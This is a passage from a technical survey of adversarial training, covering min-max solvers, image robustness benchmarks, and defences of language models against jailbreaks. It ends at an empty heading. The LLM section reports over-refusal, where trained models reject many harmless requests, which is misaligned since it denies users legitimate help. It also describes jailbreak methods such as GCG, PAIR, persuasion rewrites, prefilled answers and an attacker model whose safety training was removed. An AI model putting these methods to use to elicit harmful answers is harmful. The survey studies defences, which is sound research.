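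Most methods exceeded their published results on clean and certified accuracy at the same time, which suggests that they had not been fully tuned before. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, this was true of both SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. Recent progress was also smaller than individual papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations. It is therefore hard to credit a gain in an earlier paper to a new loss when the older methods it was compared with may have been poorly tuned.

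### Exact and smoothing solvers

Some recent algorithms try to find the global min-max value without a bound or a penalty. Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025), in *EXOTIC*, do this for losses that are convex in the defender's variables but not concave in the attacker's. They prove that if the defender has d variables, some list of d + 1 attacks is enough to determine the value:

min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, δ) = max over δ₁, …, δ_{d+1} of [ min over θ of maxᵢ L(θ, δᵢ) ]

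The toy game L = (θ − δ)² has d = 1, so two attacks are enough. The defender's best choice against δ = 1 and δ = −1 together is θ = 0, which gives a loss of 1, the true min-max value. A single attack would give only the max-min loss of 0.

For a fixed list, the defender's problem is convex and a standard solver can handle it. EXOTIC uses a tree to search over the lists, dividing the space into regions, estimating the value at one point in each and subdividing the most promising. Given enough computation, the estimate approaches the exact value. The search does not always find the best θ, because a list with the right value can still leave the defender several choices, some of which fail against other attacks. Maheshwari and colleagues give conditions that exclude this case.

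One test problem for EXOTIC is −y³ + xy, where x is the defender, y is the attacker and both lie between −1 and 1. The min-max value is 0.25, at x = 0.75. Two gradient methods failed to find this solution in 125 runs from random starting points, but EXOTIC found it. One of the gradient methods often stopped at (0, 0), where both slopes are zero and the loss is 0, although the attacker could raise the loss to 1 by choosing y = −1. In larger versions of the problem, EXOTIC brought the error close to zero with five variables per player and remained accurate with 100 attacker variables.

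The number of dimensions in the search space is (d + 1) times the number of attacker variables. With five variables per player, the space has 30 dimensions. For a linear two-class model of CIFAR-10 images, with one perturbation shared by all images, it would have 9.4 million. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. The same algorithm can handle losses that are non-convex for the defender and concave for the attacker, but in adversarial training the attacker's problem is not concave.

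Luo and colleagues allow both problems to be irregular and approximate the inner maximum by sampling perturbations. To improve the estimate, they add to each sampled loss the gain that a gradient step is guaranteed to achieve. If the gradient with respect to δ is g and changes by less than M per unit of distance, this gain is ‖g‖²/(2M) whenever the step stays inside S. In the earlier example L = θδ − δ²/2, at θ = 1, the sample δ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.375. With M = 2, the gain is 0.0625, which raises the estimate to 0.4375, closer to the true maximum of 0.5 but still below it.

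If every point of S lies within distance β of some sample, the correction makes the error proportional to β² instead of β. A smoothed version of the maximum gives usable gradients for training, and the algorithm adds samples as it runs. In a test with two attacker variables, the measured errors shrank as β^2.01 with the correction and β^1.24 without it.

The largest real problems in the paper use two medical datasets, 569 tumour records with 30 features each and 195 voice recordings with 22 features each. The model is logistic regression, and the attacker has five variables, each of which rescales a group of features identically in every record. On the tumour data, with changes of up to 35%, ordinary training had a worst-case test loss of 1.98, while the corrected method with 1,024 samples had 0.43. With only 16 samples, the correction lowered the loss relative to plain sampling by 17% on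 the tumour data and 31% on the voice data.

The correction halves the exponent in the number of samples, but that exponent still grows with the number of attacker variables. With five variables, making the error ten times smaller takes about 100,000 times as many samples with plain sampling and about 300 times as many with the correction. With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the corrected method would need 10¹⁵³⁶ times as many.

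## Min-max training of language models

For chat models, most of the research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training can target jailbreaks too, but the inner problem changes. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary), so an attacker can only change it in whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The threat model also has no agreed boundary. An image attack must stay within ε, but a jailbreak may reword the whole request or hide it in other text, as long as the harmful intent survives. There is also no single correct label, because a model can refuse or comply in many ways.

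### The adversarial loss and the utility loss

Most current methods build on a loss by Mazeika and colleagues, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, combined with a much faster attack. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y⁺ (usually a refusal) and a harmful answer y⁻. A second dataset has ordinary requests u with good answers v. Training minimises

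E[ −log p(y⁺ | x*) + log p(y⁻ | x*) ] + E[ −log p(v | u) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and x* is the attacked request. The first expectation is the adversarial loss and the second is the utility loss. The attacker chooses x* to make y⁻ as likely as possible.

Suppose that, under attack, the model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.3 and the harmful answer 0.6. The adversarial loss is 1.204 − 0.511 = 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to −2.89. The loss can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to both terms. A model that refuses every request would also have a very low adversarial loss. The utility loss penalises such blanket refusal, and Mazeika and colleagues found that training needed this loss.

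The attacker only raises the probability of y⁻, while the defender's loss also includes y⁺, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The usual weight update therefore omits a term that may be nonzero, as with the margin attacks on classifiers.

### Perturbing token embeddings

R2D2, the training method of Mazeika and colleagues, attacks with real text. It uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a suffix after the request. Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. In their continuous adversarial training (CAT), every token i gets its own perturbation δᵢ, and the attack repeats the step

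δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + α · sign(∇ log p(y⁻ | E(x) + δ)) )

Here E(x) contains the embeddings of the request, the gradient is with respect to δᵢ, and Π keeps the Euclidean length of δᵢ below ε. This is PGD with a target answer. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps and set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. The table includes CAPO, a variant of CAT:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
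| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The perturbed embeddings rarely correspond to any text. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, 14 times a radius of 0.1. Replacing even one token therefore usually moves a prompt outside the set that CAT trains on, and a low worst-case loss inside this set does not guarantee a low loss on real prompts.

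Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that the robustness carried over to text attacks. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked each with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which an attacker language model repeatedly rewrites the request. CAT made all the models more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning one model without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations contributed to the improvement.

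They also reported a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Those figures imply a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can substitute for text attacks in general.

### The preference-based version

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) replaces CAT's two losses with a comparison against the original model. Let p₀ be the original model's probability of an answer to the unattacked request, and let

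h = log( p(y⁺ | x*) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x*) / p₀(y⁻ | x) )

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is how much more strongly the attacked model prefers the safe answer than the original model did without an attack. The loss is lowest when this improvement equals the fixed value 1/(2β).

Suppose the original model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.6 and the harmful one 0.2, and an attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.6. Then h is −1.79. With β = 0.25, the target is 2 and the loss is 14.4. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.04 under attack would meet the target almost exactly, and making the harmful answer less likely than that would increase the loss. Penalizing values of h above the target keeps the model closer to the original, so CAPO needs no utility data. A smaller β sets a higher target, which increased robustness and reduced utility in the experiments.

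CAPO made Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, resist every attack in the main tests. A version with one attack step was about as robust as the ten-step version but had slightly worse utility.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They hypothesised that attacking these more abstract representations would help training remove harmful behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning may only suppress.

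Their attack is targeted, so it steers the model towards a harmful answer. Untargeted LAT, which only steers it away from the safe answer, did much worse against some attacks. PGD perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. To protect ordinary behaviour, training either mixes in benign conversations or penalises divergence from the original model's predictions on them.

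In a later implementation, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* includes LAT as a baseline and writes it as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of max over δ of [ L(y⁺) − L(y⁻) ]

Here L is the cross-entropy loss on an answer when δ perturbs the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 attack steps and four weight steps per iteration. In this form, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the model minimizes, so the game is zero-sum.

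Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of embedding and latent attacks, and compared it with refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without an attack:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
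| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

These are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Refusal training alone brought most of the improvement, except against PAIR. Adding the attacks took nine times as many passes and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 experiment has no version with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks added. On Llama-2, R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as the combined method.

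### Transfer to real prompts and over-refusal

The average success rate of several attacks can hide a weakness, because a real attacker needs only one that works. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a model as safe on a request only if it withstands both the direct request and six kinds of jailbreak, and finds that earlier methods do much worse by this standard. On Llama-3-8B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5.0%. But the success rate of PAIR rose from 67.5% to 70.0%, and that of TAP, a related attack, stayed at 47.5%. CAT seems to protect much better against text added to a request than against rewording of the request.

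MixAT, the method, tries to cover both. It first rewrites half of the harmful requests with a fixed set of persuasion strategies, then runs the embedding attack from CAT on all of them. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded, and how many of the harmless requests in XSTest the model answered. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal:

| Training | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Zephyr-7B, XSTest | Llama-3-8B, any attack | Llama-3-8B, XSTest |
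|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

MixAT trained on only one family of rewritten requests, yet on Llama-3-8B it cut the success rate of both PAIR and TAP to 2.5%, so some robustness carried over to unseen attacks. GCG still succeeded on 22.5% of requests. Adding GCG examples to training reduced this to 2.5% but made training take about eight times as long. When all the training attacks were generated against the original model instead of the current one, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25.0% for normal MixAT.

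MixAT training made Llama-3 over-refuse. The model rejected 60% of the harmless XSTest requests, although its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests can miss over-refusal because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers around a user's message that real conversations and safety tests include. In chat mode, the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me" but agreed when it began with "Could you please". Harmful requests followed the same pattern, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing.

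The measurements are also unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, both on Zephyr-7B. *MixAT* tested the released versions of these models and found the reverse ranking, with PAIR succeeding on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both studies used 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, but a reversal this large more likely comes from differences in how they ran the attack. The released LAT version of Llama-3 was also much more robust than the retrained version in the table, and at least one attack succeeded against it on 40.0% of requests.

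### A theory of transfer from in-context learning

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tried to explain mathematically why training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks. They studied a one-layer linear transformer that receives N examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and predicts the answer for a new input. An embedding matrix W first transforms the inputs. During training, an attacker may move every embedded example by up to ε. At test time, a different attacker may move the last M inputs by up to ρ before they are embedded. These altered inputs stand in for a jailbreak suffix.

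The inputs are normally distributed, and W may not map them to a higher dimension. Fu and Wang could not solve the min-max problem directly, so they minimised an upper bound on its loss, starting from a special initialisation. For the resulting model, they proved that the worst-case test error is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained W, which measure how much it stretches different directions. For fixed singular values, the bound falls as ε grows. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why CAT works.

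The conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, the test attacker in the theory adds a small continuous vector to each input, so the theory leaves out the discreteness of text, the very property that made the transfer puzzling. Second, the bound can improve while the model becomes useless, much as a chat model can be robust because it refuses every request. In one dimension, with unit variance and very many examples, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model multiplies the correct prediction by σ²/(σ² + ε²). With σ = 1, the model predicts half the correct value at ε = 1 and a tenth of it at ε = 3. As ε grows further, the prediction approaches zero for every input, and the constant in the bound absorbs the error.

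The bound also suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values. With ε = 1, singular values of 2 and 0.5 make the fraction 15.1, while two values of 1.25 make it 1.4. Fu and Wang therefore added the squared deviations of the singular values from their mean to CAT's loss, and called the method ER-CAT. They measured utility as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older model:

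| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Utility, CAT | Utility, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
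| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT raised utility on Vicuna and Mistral but lost some robustness, and it did the opposite on the other four models. The trade-off looks favourable for Vicuna but poor for Llama-3.1. Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which alone could explain the higher utility on Vicuna and Mistral. They report no run with the lower weight and no penalty. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 changed little. ER-CAT added between 87 and 203 seconds to training runs of 6 to 17 minutes.

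### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT and CAPO minimise the average loss over the attacked requests, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which adds a second maximisation. After the embedding attack, this step reweights the training examples to raise the average loss. An f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, limits how far the weights can move from equal shares. This is distributional robustness over the weights of existing examples, so it creates no new prompts.

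Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a limit r. By convex duality, the maximisation over all the weights reduces to a problem with one unknown, λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (λ + κ) · log E[ exp( L / (λ + κ) ) ]

where L is the adversarial loss of an example and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. In the gradient, an example's weight is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). If three examples have losses of 2, 1 and 0, then λ + κ = 1 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A value of 10 makes the weights nearly equal, and a value of 0.1 puts almost everything on the first example. WARDEN either solves for λ at every update or learns it along with the model.

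The next table shows the average success rate over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and the score on 40 simple harmless requests:

| Model and training | Attacks, without WARDEN | Attacks, with WARDEN | Harmless requests, without | Harmless requests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, solved λ | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, solved λ | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
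| Llama-3-8B, CAT, solved λ | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned λ | 6.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, learned λ | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

On Mistral, WARDEN more than halved the attack success rate with almost no downside. On Zephyr, the CAPO model's score on harmless requests fell by half, although its MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. The results depended heavily on λ. With λ fixed at 5, the attack success rate on Mistral was 53.6%, higher than with CAPO alone.

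The reweighting needs little computation because the attacks stay the same. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They also did not test PAIR and TAP, the two attacks that CAT had failed to withstand on Llama-3 in the MixAT study.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

An attacker language model can rewrite the whole request and can learn during training, as the attack networks for images did. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. In this method, Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request without changing its intent. It then answers the new prompt as defender. In each role, the model reasons before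 it responds, and the other role does not see that reasoning.

Other models judge whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. Reinforcement learning then trains the shared weights on both roles. The harmless seeds are there to stop the defender from refusing everything.

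Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified zero-sum version of this game. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt has a reward of at least zero, which counts as safe. The defender can always refuse and earn exactly zero, so its expected reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

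The guarantee is only as reliable as the reward model, and a defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies it. Training adds rewards for format and for preserving the seed's intent, so the game used in training differs from the one in the proof. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and it reduced attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

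### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) objects to both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue that a model able to write attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also point out that an attacker whose reward is the opposite of the defender's can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful.

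Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker ρ and a defender π with separate weights. From a seed s of class c (harmful or harmless), the attacker writes a prompt x, and the defender answers with y. The two objectives are

max over ρ of E[ R_att − β log( ρ(x | c, s) / ρ_ref(x | c, s) ) ]

max over π of E[ R_def − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The second term in each objective keeps the model close to a reference model, which also keeps the attacks readable. The defender's reward R_def favours helpful answers to harmless seeds and deflections of harmful ones, where a deflection gives safe information on a related subject. The attacker's reward R_att instead favours compliance with harmful seeds and deflection of harmless ones. Gibberish gets the attacker little reward in either case, and a prompt that does not preserve the seed's intent always ranks below one that does.

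Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can choose the probability of every text freely. For each prompt, the penalty makes the defender's problem strongly concave, so it has one solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_def/β). Given this defender, the attacker's problem has one solution for the same reason. The equilibrium is not necessarily safe. For example, if the reference model complies or deflects with equal probability, and the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, the defender at equilibrium complies with a probability of 0.005% for β = 0.1 but 27% for β = 1.

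The proof also assumes that the best defender can depend on the seed and its class, but the actual defender receives only the prompt. If the attacker turns a harmful and a harmless seed into the same ambiguous prompt, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each seed. The defender's solution then depends on the attacker, and the proof no longer applies.

The algorithm trains on comparisons, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than numerical scores from a judge:

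1. The attacker writes two prompts from one seed.
2. The defender writes two answers to each prompt.
3. A judge model picks the better answer to each prompt, and the defender learns to prefer it.
4. The judge compares the two prompts by their winning answers, and the attacker learns to prefer the more successful prompt.

For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the defender's loss is

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) ) ] )

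where σ is the logistic function. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the attacker uses the same loss for its prompts. At first π equals π_ref and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the winner and halving that of the loser lowers it to 0.626. Exponential moving averages of both models' weights generate the texts.

Paulus and colleagues trained two defenders for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or at most 768 GPU-hours. MixAT took less than two GPU-hours for a model of similar size. For the Llama experiments they needed an attacker whose safety training had been undone, because the normal model refused to write attacks. They then ran new attacks against each finished defender:

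| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Arena-Hard | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.5 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 52.2 | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 61.3 | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.6 | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 13.6 | 72.8% |
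| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 41.0 | 69.9% |

Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult ordinary requests. AdvGame was far more robust than self-play to PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, as AdvGame's own attacker does. It was about as robust as self-play to GCG, whose suffixes are mostly unreadable. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks with unreadable suffixes from training. They describe the loss of compliance as slight, but the Llama defender refused 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

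The low Arena-Hard score of the Self-RedTeam Llama may partly reflect the settings Paulus and colleagues used when they trained the model themselves. Liu and colleagues warn that training on the game reward alone can harm conversational ability, and they offer an optional loss on ordinary data to prevent this.

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen and tested each version with fixed sets of jailbreak prompts:

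| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the averaged weights and the pairwise judge, neither of which requires a game. Training the attacker made less difference than either, and almost none on HarmBench. Another version, which replaced the comparisons with numerical rewards and reinforcement learning, is similar to Self-RedTeam except for its separate weights and non-zero-sum reward. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.9% for this version and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak, where the rates were 22.3% and 41.1%.

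## How much of the robustness comes from the solver

Papers on new solvers often change the network, the training schedule or the loss along with the attack, so a higher robust accuracy may have little to do with the solver. The FastAT Benchmark by Pan and Yao removes many of these differences. They reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each of them for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. Every method used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, without any extra data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for eight of the methods, with the training time on CIFAR-10:

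| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time (seconds) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| PGD without averaged weights | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% |
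| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% |

NuAT and LIET are single-step methods. NuAT introduced the nuclear-norm penalty that Pan's method also uses, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The two are almost equal on CIFAR-10, but NuAT has the lowest accuracy in the table on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan found that the penalty alone, at the strength that works on CIFAR-10, does harm on harder datasets, so retuning might help NuAT. LIET beat averaged PGD by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is no larger than the variation between seeds, but it trained in less than half the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so they may have known its best settings better than those of rival methods.

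The cleanest comparison of solvers in the table is between N-FGSM and averaged PGD, because N-FGSM changes the attack without adding a penalty to the loss. PGD's more thorough search gains 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes about 3.5 times as long. NuAT comes closer to PGD on CIFAR-10, but it also adds a penalty to the loss, so its result isn't evidence that a single step finds perturbations as harmful as PGD's. PGD might gain from the same penalty.

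Averaging the weights made a larger difference than the choice between the best methods. It raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, while NuAT and LIET are only 0.1 points apart on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, averaging lengthened training by only 1% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. Without averaging, PGD is no more robust than Free training, so a comparison that averages the weights only for a new method can make that method look far better than PGD.

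### Limits of the benchmark

Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it. The memory figures suggest that plain PGD was the only exception. It used 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while averaged PGD and every other method used at least 1.39 GB. A second copy of the weights would explain part of the difference. If so, the benchmark measures the effect of averaging on PGD but not on the single-step methods.

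For each run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This rule is fair to methods that peak early, but it hides later collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3%, although its robustness disappears if training continues. Its clean accuracy of 69.2% suggests that the selected checkpoint came from early in training. The 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in Pan's study came from this benchmark.

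The rule can also select a network with masked gradients. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of the runs were alike, the third scored only about 3%. Under PGD-10 the average was 50.7% and the standard deviation 3.5 points, so every run was above 45% and selection by PGD-10 would not have detected the failure.

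The ranking of the better methods also depends on the test attack. LIET scores 1.8 points higher than averaged PGD under PGD-50 but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting occurs while the training attack still works. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, continued PGD training long after the first cut in the learning rate and recorded robust accuracy under PGD throughout:

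| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images while it fell on the test images. So optimizing the min-max objective further on the training set was making the network less robust on new images.

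Early stopping selects a checkpoint from near the peak of robust accuracy, and much of the apparent progress since 2017 came from this choice. Rice and colleagues found that a TRADES network's robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under a 20-step attack, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. They chose these checkpoints on the test set, which could inflate the results, but a separate experiment with a smaller network suggests that the effect is small. That network reached 53.1% when they chose the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images and 53.3% when they chose it on the test set.

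Gowal, Qin and colleagues stopped TRADES and PGD training early and used stronger test attacks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). TRADES reached 51.9% and PGD training 50.8%, so the TRADES loss still gave a small advantage. MART also reached 51.9%, but it tended to mask gradients. One large MART network had 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.6% under the stronger attacks, which casts doubt on MART's larger lead in the earlier comparison, which used PGD-20.

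Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images. None did better than early stopping alone. Larger networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still dropped between those two points. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

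Robust overfitting nearly disappears with enough data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained on 20 million images generated by a diffusion model. The best checkpoint then appeared at the end of training, whereas without generated images it appeared before epoch 90 of 400. The paper concludes that early stopping is much less important when there is sufficient data. This suggests that a shortage of training images is a main cause of robust overfitting.

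### Why weight averaging helps

The benchmark uses the same moving average as Pan. This average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10, so random movements largely cancel out.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 1, the loss exceeds its minimum by (w − 1)², and noise makes w alternate between 0.7 and 1.3. The current weight then always has an excess loss of 0.09, while its average stays close to 1 and has almost none. Cutting the learning rate would also reduce the noise, but robust overfitting starts soon after such a cut. Averaging may therefore provide much of the stability of a low learning rate with less overfitting. Because the average lags behind the current weights, Pan can also reset collapsed weights to it.

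Averaging the weights doesn't replace early stopping, because if the current weights lose robustness for long enough, the average eventually does too. The benchmark uses both for averaged PGD.

The six-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably overstates what averaging adds to well-tuned PGD training. Gowal and colleagues report that averaging helped about as much as switching to TRADES, which added 1.1 points in their comparison. The benchmark's PGD baseline also looks weak. Its accuracy under PGD-10 is 48.4%, compared with 53.1% for the PreAct ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues stopped early. Averaged PGD reaches 55.1% in the benchmark, only two points above that early-stopped model. The baseline may be weak because the benchmark changes the learning rate gradually. Rice and colleagues found that none of their smoother schedules matched the peak reached after a sudden cut.

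### Strengthening only the attack

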